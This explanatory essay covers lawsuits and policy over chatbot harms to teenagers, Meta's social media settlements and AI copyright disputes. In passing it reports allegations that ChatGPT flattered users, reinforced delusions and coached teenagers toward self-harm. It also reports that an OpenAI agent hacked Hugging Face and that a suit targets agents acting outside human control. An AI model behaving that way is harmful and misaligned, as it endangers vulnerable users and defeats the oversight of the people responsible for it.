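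Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him dangerous information.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In November 2025 it argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. This last argument is another form of the appeal to free choice, since it holds a boy in crisis to a contract that he was too young to make alone. The first two are stronger because they address causation. OpenAI has also acknowledged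 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which supports the general complaint about the product but doesn't establish what happened in Adam's case.

Many more families have sued since. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (October 2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, mentioned dozens of private suits against OpenAI but no verdicts.

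### How many teenagers, and how much harm?

Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend on how a survey defines them. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The Pew Research Center asked teenagers about particular products that autumn. Nine percent said they used Character.AI, and 59 percent said they used ChatGPT. In the same survey, 12 percent said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

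Pew's 12 percent is a better guide to how many teenagers rely on a chatbot as a confidant than the share who have ever tried a companion, since some may have tried one only once out of curiosity. Twelve percent would still be a few million teenagers. The figure also shows why campaigners shifted their attention from specialized companion services to ChatGPT, which far more teenagers use.

There is much less evidence that chatbots harm young people than that young people use them. No study has established how many young people chatbots have harmed, or that using one raises the risk of suicide. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But lonely people may use it more, and all the participants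 were adults.

Some young people say chatbots help them. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 percent of them found the advice helpful. They may be poor judges of the advice, since they might also find a flattering chatbot helpful.

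So many people use chatbots that individual suicides are hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users of all ages, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death that follows such a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But a safeguard that failed for one in a hundred of them would fail about 12,000 people in a week.

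### What the companies and legislatures changed

Companies have changed their products without waiting for better studies. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by late November it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, even though conversation is the service's main attraction. OpenAI added parental controls and break reminders, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. According to Fortune, Common Sense Media reported in October that some of these protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

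New York's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from those minors. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue.

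Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it could amount to a ban on minors' use of them. In Congress, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for minors outright.

### Eight states against OpenAI

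State attorneys general have since taken the charge to court themselves. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, with help from a law firm that had a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, and the company promised to respond "constructively".

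On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance, and that Arkansas and Montana accuse it of unlawfully collecting children's data.

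The suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, which New Mexico used to win $942 million from Meta. This turns a charge of harming children into one of deceit, because the states have to show that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. That may be easier than proving that a conversation caused a particular death. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made both accusations when she said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

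OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has age-specific protections many other AI products lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI may have a point about timing, because all of the states' examples could predate ChatGPT for Teens. According to the Platformer summary, OpenAI will probably also argue, as Meta did, that its output is protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

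The cases are only weeks old and none has gone to trial, so the states' claims about ChatGPT's effect on children are still allegations. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives one lawyer's unofficial count of about 80 suits against OpenAI that are over injuries or were brought by states.

The coalition is also less bipartisan than the group that signed the 2025 letter. Of the eight attorneys general, only Arizona's Kris Mayes is a Democrat. Her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* makes much the same accusation as her Republican colleagues do, and New York is leading a separate investigation of OpenAI by 42 states. Democrats seem to share the concern, though fewer have sued so far.

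### What the charge leaves alone

Accusing a company of harming children invites remedies that apply only to children. If a chatbot is wrong for a 14-year-old because of his age, the company can check ages, give teenagers a milder version and keep selling the original to everyone else. Florida, for example, asked for civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting some data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused Altman of choosing "the AI race over the safety and security of kids", but OpenAI could comply with the requested order without slowing its AI development.

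The charge of harming children threatened tobacco companies more than it threatens AI companies. DiFranza and colleagues noted that children and teenagers made up 90 percent of new smokers. These young smokers bought only 3.3 percent of the cigarettes, but a tobacco company that could not recruit them would slowly run out of customers. AI companies do not depend on recruiting the young, because adults and businesses readily adopt their products. Giving up teenage users would cost a frontier AI company some revenue but probably would not slow its work on more powerful models.

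The eight states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that such models are aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists this demand too. A court that granted it would directly regulate the development of advanced AI.

But the demand follows from another part of the suits, about OpenAI's AI agents, and has little to do with children. One of those agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in an incident that became public in July 2026. Idaho cites "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence as "lost loved ones". A judge could accept everything the states allege about teenagers and still find no reason in it to restrict self-improving models.

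Harm to children may still help the larger charge politically by bringing in people who would not otherwise have taken up the subject. Iowa's record suggests that the two concerns at least attract the same officials. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) shows that in August Bird led 15 states in responding to the Hugging Face attack, a year after she signed the letter about children and two months before she sued. In November the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, joined three other organizations in suing five frontier AI companies over AI agents that acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with hacking, and its case barely depends on harm to children.

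### Is it a moral panic?

Adults have accused comic books, television and video games of ruining children, often on weak evidence. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a recurring pattern in which a new technology alarms parents, politicians demand answers, and researchers start from scratch. The researchers reach sound conclusions only after the public has started worrying about something newer. Skeptics can easily fit companion chatbots into this pattern, because there have been a few deaths and many lawsuits but almost no research on causes.

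A panic has drawbacks. Age checks can require everyone, including adults, to hand over identity documents or a face scan. A ban would take chatbots away from teenagers who find them helpful, including some who have nobody else to talk to. The charge of harming children is also unusually hard to argue against, because anyone who questions the evidence can look indifferent to children's deaths, so weak versions of the charge may go unchallenged.

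Defenders of the charge reply that protecting children should not have to wait for a perfect study. The Joe Camel campaign had already ended by the time Pierce and colleagues published, and cigarettes were killing people. Defenders can also point out that a comic book is the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot responds to an individual child's despair and leaves a transcript. Courts and researchers can examine what it wrote to a child in danger, even if they cannot settle what would have happened without it.

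The reply justifies some measures much better than others. Nobody needs a long-term study to decide that a chatbot should not conduct a sexual role-play with a child and should direct a suicidal teenager to human help. Those rules do little harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated. Keeping all minors away from chatbots would have much larger downsides, and the research so far does not show that it would do more good than harm.

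## Social media's "Big Tobacco moment" and what it changed

Social media companies were accused of harming children years before AI companies were. In the fall of 2021, a former Facebook employee released internal research on teenagers, and senators said the industry had reached its "Big Tobacco moment", when a company's own documents turn the public and the law against it. Five years later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, has agreed to pay most American states at least $12.1 billion, and New Mexico has won nearly another $26 billion from it in court, subject to appeal. Meta also has more users than in 2021 and more than twice the revenue.

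### Facebook's research on teenage girls

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to Congress, financial regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper began publishing them that September. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In another study, among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 6 percent of Americans and 13 percent of Britons traced them to Instagram. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress in March 2021 that social apps could be good for mental health.

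Richard Blumenthal, who had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, chaired the Senate hearing at which Haugen testified. He said Big Tech faced a "jaw-dropping moment of truth" like Big Tobacco's. Senator Ed Markey compared Instagram to a child's first cigarette. Haugen also drew the parallel, reminding the senators that the government had acted once it learned that tobacco companies were hiding the harm they did.

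The comparison with tobacco is stronger on concealment than on harm. Tobacco companies had hidden evidence about a product that causes cancer, while Facebook's slides recorded what teenagers said about their own feelings. Facebook pointed out that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already struggled with body image. On each of the other 11 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with it said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Teenagers may misjudge what makes them feel better or worse, so these answers prove neither harm nor benefit. But parents would have wanted to know about the slides, and Facebook told them only the good news. That September it paused its plans for an Instagram for children under 13.

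### Congress stalls and the states go ahead

In February 2022 Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. It would have given platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Republican leaders there feared that officials would use the duty to censor conservatives, while civil liberties and LGBT groups feared that it would keep information about sexuality from teenagers. Tobacco regulators never had this problem, because cigarettes aren't a form of speech. In late 2025 House Republicans drafted a version that dropped the duty of care and would have overridden state laws.

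States passed their own laws, and federal judges blocked many of them. These included California's 2022 code for designing products with children in mind, and laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, brought most of the cases. The judges found that the laws probably restricted too much lawful speech, not that social media was safe. Some also objected to making adults prove their age.

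In 2025 the courts gave states more freedom to regulate social media. One appeals court upheld most of a California law on "addictive" feeds, and another let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14. The Supreme Court allowed Mississippi to enforce a parental consent law while a challenge continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That November, Meta (2025) filed its own suit against California's attorney general over the feeds law.

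### Phone bans and minimum ages

School phone bans met less resistance. A school can keep phones out of lessons without proving that Instagram is harmful, and the rule doesn't restrict any company's speech. Florida passed a statewide law in 2023, and by the end of 2025 more than 30 states restricted phones in schools. The benefits look modest so far. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that mental well-being was no better at schools with strict phone rules. The economists David Figlio and Umut Özek found that in a large Florida district, suspensions rose in the first year of a ban and test scores rose in the second.

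Australia went much further. Since December 10, 2025, the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, so the law puts the responsibility on the companies, as the comparison with tobacco did. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one with a false age.

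Denmark and Malaysia announced similar plans in November 2025, and France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026. Such a law was easier to pass in Australia than in the United States because Australia's constitution protects speech less than the First Amendment does, though Reddit has challenged the Australian law.

### Meta on trial

American plaintiffs had more success by attacking how companies designed their products and what they told the public. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of building features "to entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare youth and teens", as quoted in LAist's *California leads coalition suing Meta over alleged harms*. They had begun investigating after the *Journal*'s reports, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

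Cases brought by individuals reached juries first. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the $6 million verdict stand. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The amount is trivial to either company, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

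Lawyers in the chatbot suits now hope to emulate New Mexico's child safety case, in which Meta was ordered to pay a total of $942 million. In March a jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps, which led to penalties of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features and improve its age checks. Meta said it would appeal (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

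The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18 and ended eight days later in a settlement, before Zuckerberg could testify. A federal judge approved the deal the same day. Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco deals of the 1990s. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It will owe another $5 billion if its main rivals accept comparable terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. By October, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) put the settlement at $18 billion and the number of states at 48.

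The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists what Meta must change. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm. If rivals sign up, the daily limit falls to one hour. These changes are larger than those Congress or most states had imposed. A settlement can also go further than a law might, because a company that has agreed to the terms would struggle to argue that they are unconstitutional.

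Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that some critics thought the terms too weak. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out that they do not restrict infinite scroll. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding and the public may never see the reports. Private plaintiffs and school districts can still sue. According to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* (2026), a second trial with individual plaintiffs, who blame endless scrolling among other features, began against Meta and Snap in late October.

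The largest penalty, which has little to do with children, came on October 21, when Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) explains that a jury had counted 43.9 million violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The total came to almost $219.5 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the false statements, relied on them or suffered from them. The company has signaled that it will appeal, and the debt grows by 15 percent a year while it does.

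The state won without showing that any of the misleading promises had caused an injury, so the size of the penalty is a poor measure of how much damage Facebook did.

### Condemned and still growing

Before the Oakland trial, Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* reported that the case could be worth a trillion dollars and that one legal expert considered it "existential" for the industry. Meta's results suggest otherwise. The 2021 user figure comes from Meta's *Announces New Financial Reporting Segment Structure Beginning in Fourth Quarter 2021* (2021), the 2026 revenue from Meta (2026), and the earlier share price from Coinspeaker's *FB Stock Up 2% in Pre-market* (2021).

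| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $29.0 billion | $64.6 billion |
| People using a Meta app each day, September | 2.81 billion | 3.64 billion |
| Share price | $328.69 (October 25) | $586.78 (August 7) |

The share price fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, interrupting its rise. Investors mostly blamed competition from TikTok, heavy spending on virtual worlds and Apple's limits on tracking users. BusinessLIVE's *Facebook warns of headwinds after robust growth* (2021) already described the Apple problem in the month Haugen testified. The August 2026 price is from the morning after Judge Biedscheid's ruling, when the shares fell half a percent and then regained most of the loss.

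Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes the fall in profit largely to a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen from $20.5 billion to about $22.9 billion. Spread over ten years, however, the guaranteed payments come to about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, which makes the title of Patton's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (2026) defensible.

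The New Mexico penalty equals about two-fifths of Meta's 2025 profit. Even so, Meta's shares rose by as much as 7 percent after it reported its results within hours of the ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Strong sales explain some of the rise, and investors may also expect an appeals court to reduce the penalty.

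The 1998 tobacco settlement, worth about $206 billion over 25 years, helped cut smoking by pushing up the price of cigarettes. Instagram is free, so a payment by Meta doesn't make it more expensive for teenagers. Any drop in their use would have to come from the time limits in Meta's settlement.

Public opinion of the industry has worsened more than its business has. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with high confidence in large technology companies fell from about a third in 2020 to about a quarter in 2025, though part of the fall came before Haugen's disclosures. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2024, though only 14 percent said this of its effect on themselves. About six in ten teenagers used Instagram in both 2022 and 2025.

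### Why the charge outran its results

Social media platforms had a legal immunity that tobacco companies lacked. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it long shielded platforms from most claims. A parent could not easily sue Instagram over a post that encouraged starvation, even if Instagram's software had recommended it. Plaintiffs took years to find a way around this, which was to sue over features such as notifications and over the companies' own statements.

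Researchers also disagree about the harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused a decline in teenagers' mental health that began in the early 2010s. Some of the best evidence for his view comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one group at a time. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students' answers to health surveys before and after Facebook reached their campus. Students' mental health worsened by about a fifth as much as it does when people lose their jobs. The staggered opening makes this more convincing than a correlation, but the students were mostly adults, and they used a much simpler website than today's Instagram.

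By contrast, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being among 355,358 surveyed adolescents. Eating potatoes was linked to well-being nearly as strongly. Haidt and his allies reply that this average combines television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

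Both sides could be partly right, because a small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Such harm would justify changing the features that trap heavy users, but it does not make Instagram as dangerous as cigarettes. The US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, went beyond the evidence when he called in 2024 for a social media warning label modeled on the ones for cigarettes.

People also value these products, though perhaps less than their use implies. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many of them apparently used the apps because everyone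 else did, which weakens the defense that users choose freely. It also explains why so few users leave a platform when it is condemned, since someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay.

Lobbying contributed to the failure of the Kids Online Safety Act, though it is hard to say how much. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, the year the act died in the House. It has also promoted bills that would shift the burden of checking ages to Apple's and Google's app stores. But 91 senators still voted for the act, and many of its opponents had no connection with Meta.

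### What carried over to AI

In May 2023, Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said, and he urged his colleagues to act on AI before the harm occurred. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety.

Lawyers moved faster. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which the former asbestos lawyer Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, helped bring the Garcia case against Character.AI. It reused its argument from social media cases that a company is responsible for its product's design, regardless of what anyone writes on it. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid's order covers both social media and AI, because it also limits how Meta's chatbots may interact with children.

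AI companies have weaker immunity than the platforms had. Section 230 covers what other people post, but a chatbot composes its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not protect generative AI. AI companies can still raise a free speech defense and shift responsibility to parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, another group behind the Garcia case, criticized Meta's settlement for relying on parental controls. Such controls are also among the protections OpenAI introduced after the Raine family sued.

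Meta's terms with the states offer a more hopeful precedent. The company accepted a one-hour limit for teenagers on condition that TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept one too, so a firm that won't restrain itself alone may do so if its competitors do the same. But the states could offer this bargain only after years of investigation, and only because they could describe children's injuries to a jury. People who accuse an industry of risking a future catastrophe don't yet have injured plaintiffs.

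The accusation also did not keep Meta out of AI development. In the quarter when it booked the settlement, Meta launched its first frontier AI model and spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, about twice the maximum it could owe under the original deal. Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

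## Taking without permission: AI companies as thieves of creative work

Writers, musicians, artists and news publishers can already point to harm from AI companies, which copied their books, songs, pictures and articles to train models, usually without asking or paying. People now use those models to produce work that competes with theirs. The creators call this theft. Their accusation has led to a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known payout in a copyright case, and helped stop the British government from changing the law in the companies' favor. AI companies can settle this accusation with money more easily than the others they face.

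### What happens to a book in training

Training begins with copying. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers collect billions of items, many from the internet, and remove duplicates and poor-quality material. Software then breaks text into words or parts of words and turns each into a number. The model receives the start of a sentence and predicts the next word. After each prediction, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. Developers train many image models to remove random noise added to pictures.

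People dispute the word "theft" partly because a finished language model does not normally contain a file of any book. It holds statistical patterns from so much text that one novel hardly changes them. Someone who steals a bicycle leaves the owner without it, but a novelist whose book a company copies still has the book, though she may lose a fee or some future sales. American law also distinguishes copying from stealing. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not "stolen" goods under a federal law against transporting stolen property. Copyright also covers only an author's expression, so anyone may read a biography and repeat the facts in it.

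But the developer did copy the whole book, and copyright restricts copying. Some models can also reproduce long stretches of their training text. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

Courts disagree about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial, so the London ruling left the larger question open.

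"Theft" is a poor name for the legal wrong, which is copyright infringement. It works better as a moral accusation, because the complaint is that AI companies took something valuable from other people without asking.

### Silent songs and matching front pages

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and called this its preferred option. Creators replied that the plan put the burden on the wrong party. A photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of websites cannot easily opt out on all of them.

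On February 25, 2025, the last day of the government's consultation, British newspapers ran matching covers with the slogan "Make It Fair". The News Media Association, which represents publishers, coordinated the protest. The same day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its 12 track titles form a sentence saying that the government must not "legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". The album's organizer was Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its claim that training on copyrighted work was fair.

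The dispute then held up a data bill. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose which works they had used, and the Commons repeatedly removed the requirement. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the government eventually compromised by agreeing to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 18, 2026.

When the report came out, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option". According to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, 3 percent of consultation respondents had backed the opt-out. Most respondents came from the creative industries and many used template letters, so the figure doesn't measure British opinion. Some AI developers also disliked the plan because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries.

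The creators had blocked the change they feared, but they did not get the disclosure rules they wanted. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that companies still need a licence to copy protected works for commercial training in Britain. However, most developers train their models abroad, where British copyright does not apply. In October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage complained in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that nobody knew which minister was responsible for the subject. The same month, a leaked plan showed Australia considering its own opt-out, a year after it had ruled out an exemption, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

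American creators began a similar campaign on January 22, 2026, under the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Its organizer, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition that includes the record labels' trade association and the unions for actors and musicians, so it unites employers and workers who often oppose each other. The radio station WSTW reported that nearly 800 creators supported the launch, including Cyndi Lauper, Questlove and R.E.M. The Authors Guild lists George Saunders, Jodi Picoult and Jonathan Franzen among the writers who signed. The campaign bought advertisements in *The New York Times*, which was also a partner. Its supporters wanted to stop Congress from exempting AI training from copyright, and an appeal published by script.ie (2026) cited the British musicians as proof that they could.

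The campaign's language is severe, but its demands are much milder. *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), in the musicians' union magazine Allegro, calls the companies "profit-hungry" and their copying a "massive rip-off". The signatories want all AI companies to seek licences, as some already do, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026), but they have not asked anyone to stop building AI.

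### The $1.5 billion settlement

American AI companies defend their copying as fair use, which allows some uses of a work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it transforms the work into something new; the kind of work; how much of the work was copied; and the effect on the work's market. By March 2026, creators and other copyright owners had reportedly filed more than 70 lawsuits over AI in the United States.

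In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025).

Anthropic had won on the main issue, but it could still owe damages for the piracy. The law allows up to $150,000 a work for willful infringement, and 482,460 works eventually qualified for the case, so damages could have reached about $72 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books.

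After legal fees and costs, that comes to about $3,127 for each claimed book, according to a calculation reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. The settlement pays nothing for books whose publishers had not registered the copyright in the United States. One author complained that her publisher's failure to register three books had cost her $4,500. Several parties have appealed, mostly over lawyers' fees, and about 100 authors and publishers opted out and sued separately.

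Both sides called the outcome a victory. The authors' lawyer pointed to the record sum. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) quotes Anthropic's deputy general counsel, who told the Associated Press that the case showed "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". That overstates the result, because Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. The settlement does not show that training is theft, either. The authors' strongest claim was about how Anthropic got the books, and it would have been just as strong if the company had never trained a model on them.

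### Judges who disagree about fair use

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence that Meta's model hurt sales of their books. He said his ruling did not make such training lawful in general, and he expected better-prepared authors to win many cases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the US Copyright Office had found a month earlier that some training may be fair use and some may not.

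The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a rival search engine. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that 2,243 of the summaries were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

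Copyright owners were delighted with the ruling, and Madigan (2026) titled his piece *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court was more cautious. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made a point of saying the case was not about generative AI. Ross's tool found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, and it competed directly with the service whose material Ross had used. A novelist suing OpenAI has a harder task, because ChatGPT is not a substitute for any one novel.

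A case in New York may resolve more. In October 2026, OpenAI was asking Judge Sidney Stein to rule in its favor without a trial on claims by authors and news publishers.

### Popular, but rarely the first concern

Americans who have an opinion mostly side with the creators. In May 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 12,841 adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Forty-four percent said no, 20 percent said yes, and 36 percent were undecided. Opposition was similar in both parties, at 48 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats. The question also covers what ordinary people post online, so some respondents may have been thinking of their own data instead of artists' work.

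In a later poll, from July 2025, a far larger majority, 87 percent of Donald Trump's voters, agreed that developers of for-profit models should have to ask writers and artists before training on their work. The Human Artistry Campaign sponsored the poll, according to Mediaite's *Poll*. The wording helped produce this majority, since it named sympathetic victims and mentioned profit. Neither poll's question asked whether artists should be paid, and someone could want companies to ask first without having a view on the price.

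Americans seem to respond to the charge when they hear it but seldom raise it themselves. In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. Art and intellectual property came up least often of 13 themes, behind the environment, which 12 percent mentioned. Long-term existential risk came up in 20 percent of the interviews. The participants were volunteers and did not represent the country, but they answered without being shown a list of worries. YouGov adds that a similar theme drew the strongest engagement in Britain, where the protests had been more prominent.

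### Is a model like a student?

AI companies reply that a model learns from books much as a person does, and that nobody needs a licence to read a thousand thrillers and then write one. Alsup accepted this argument and compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison two days later because a teacher doesn't create a product that lets one person quickly produce endless competing works.

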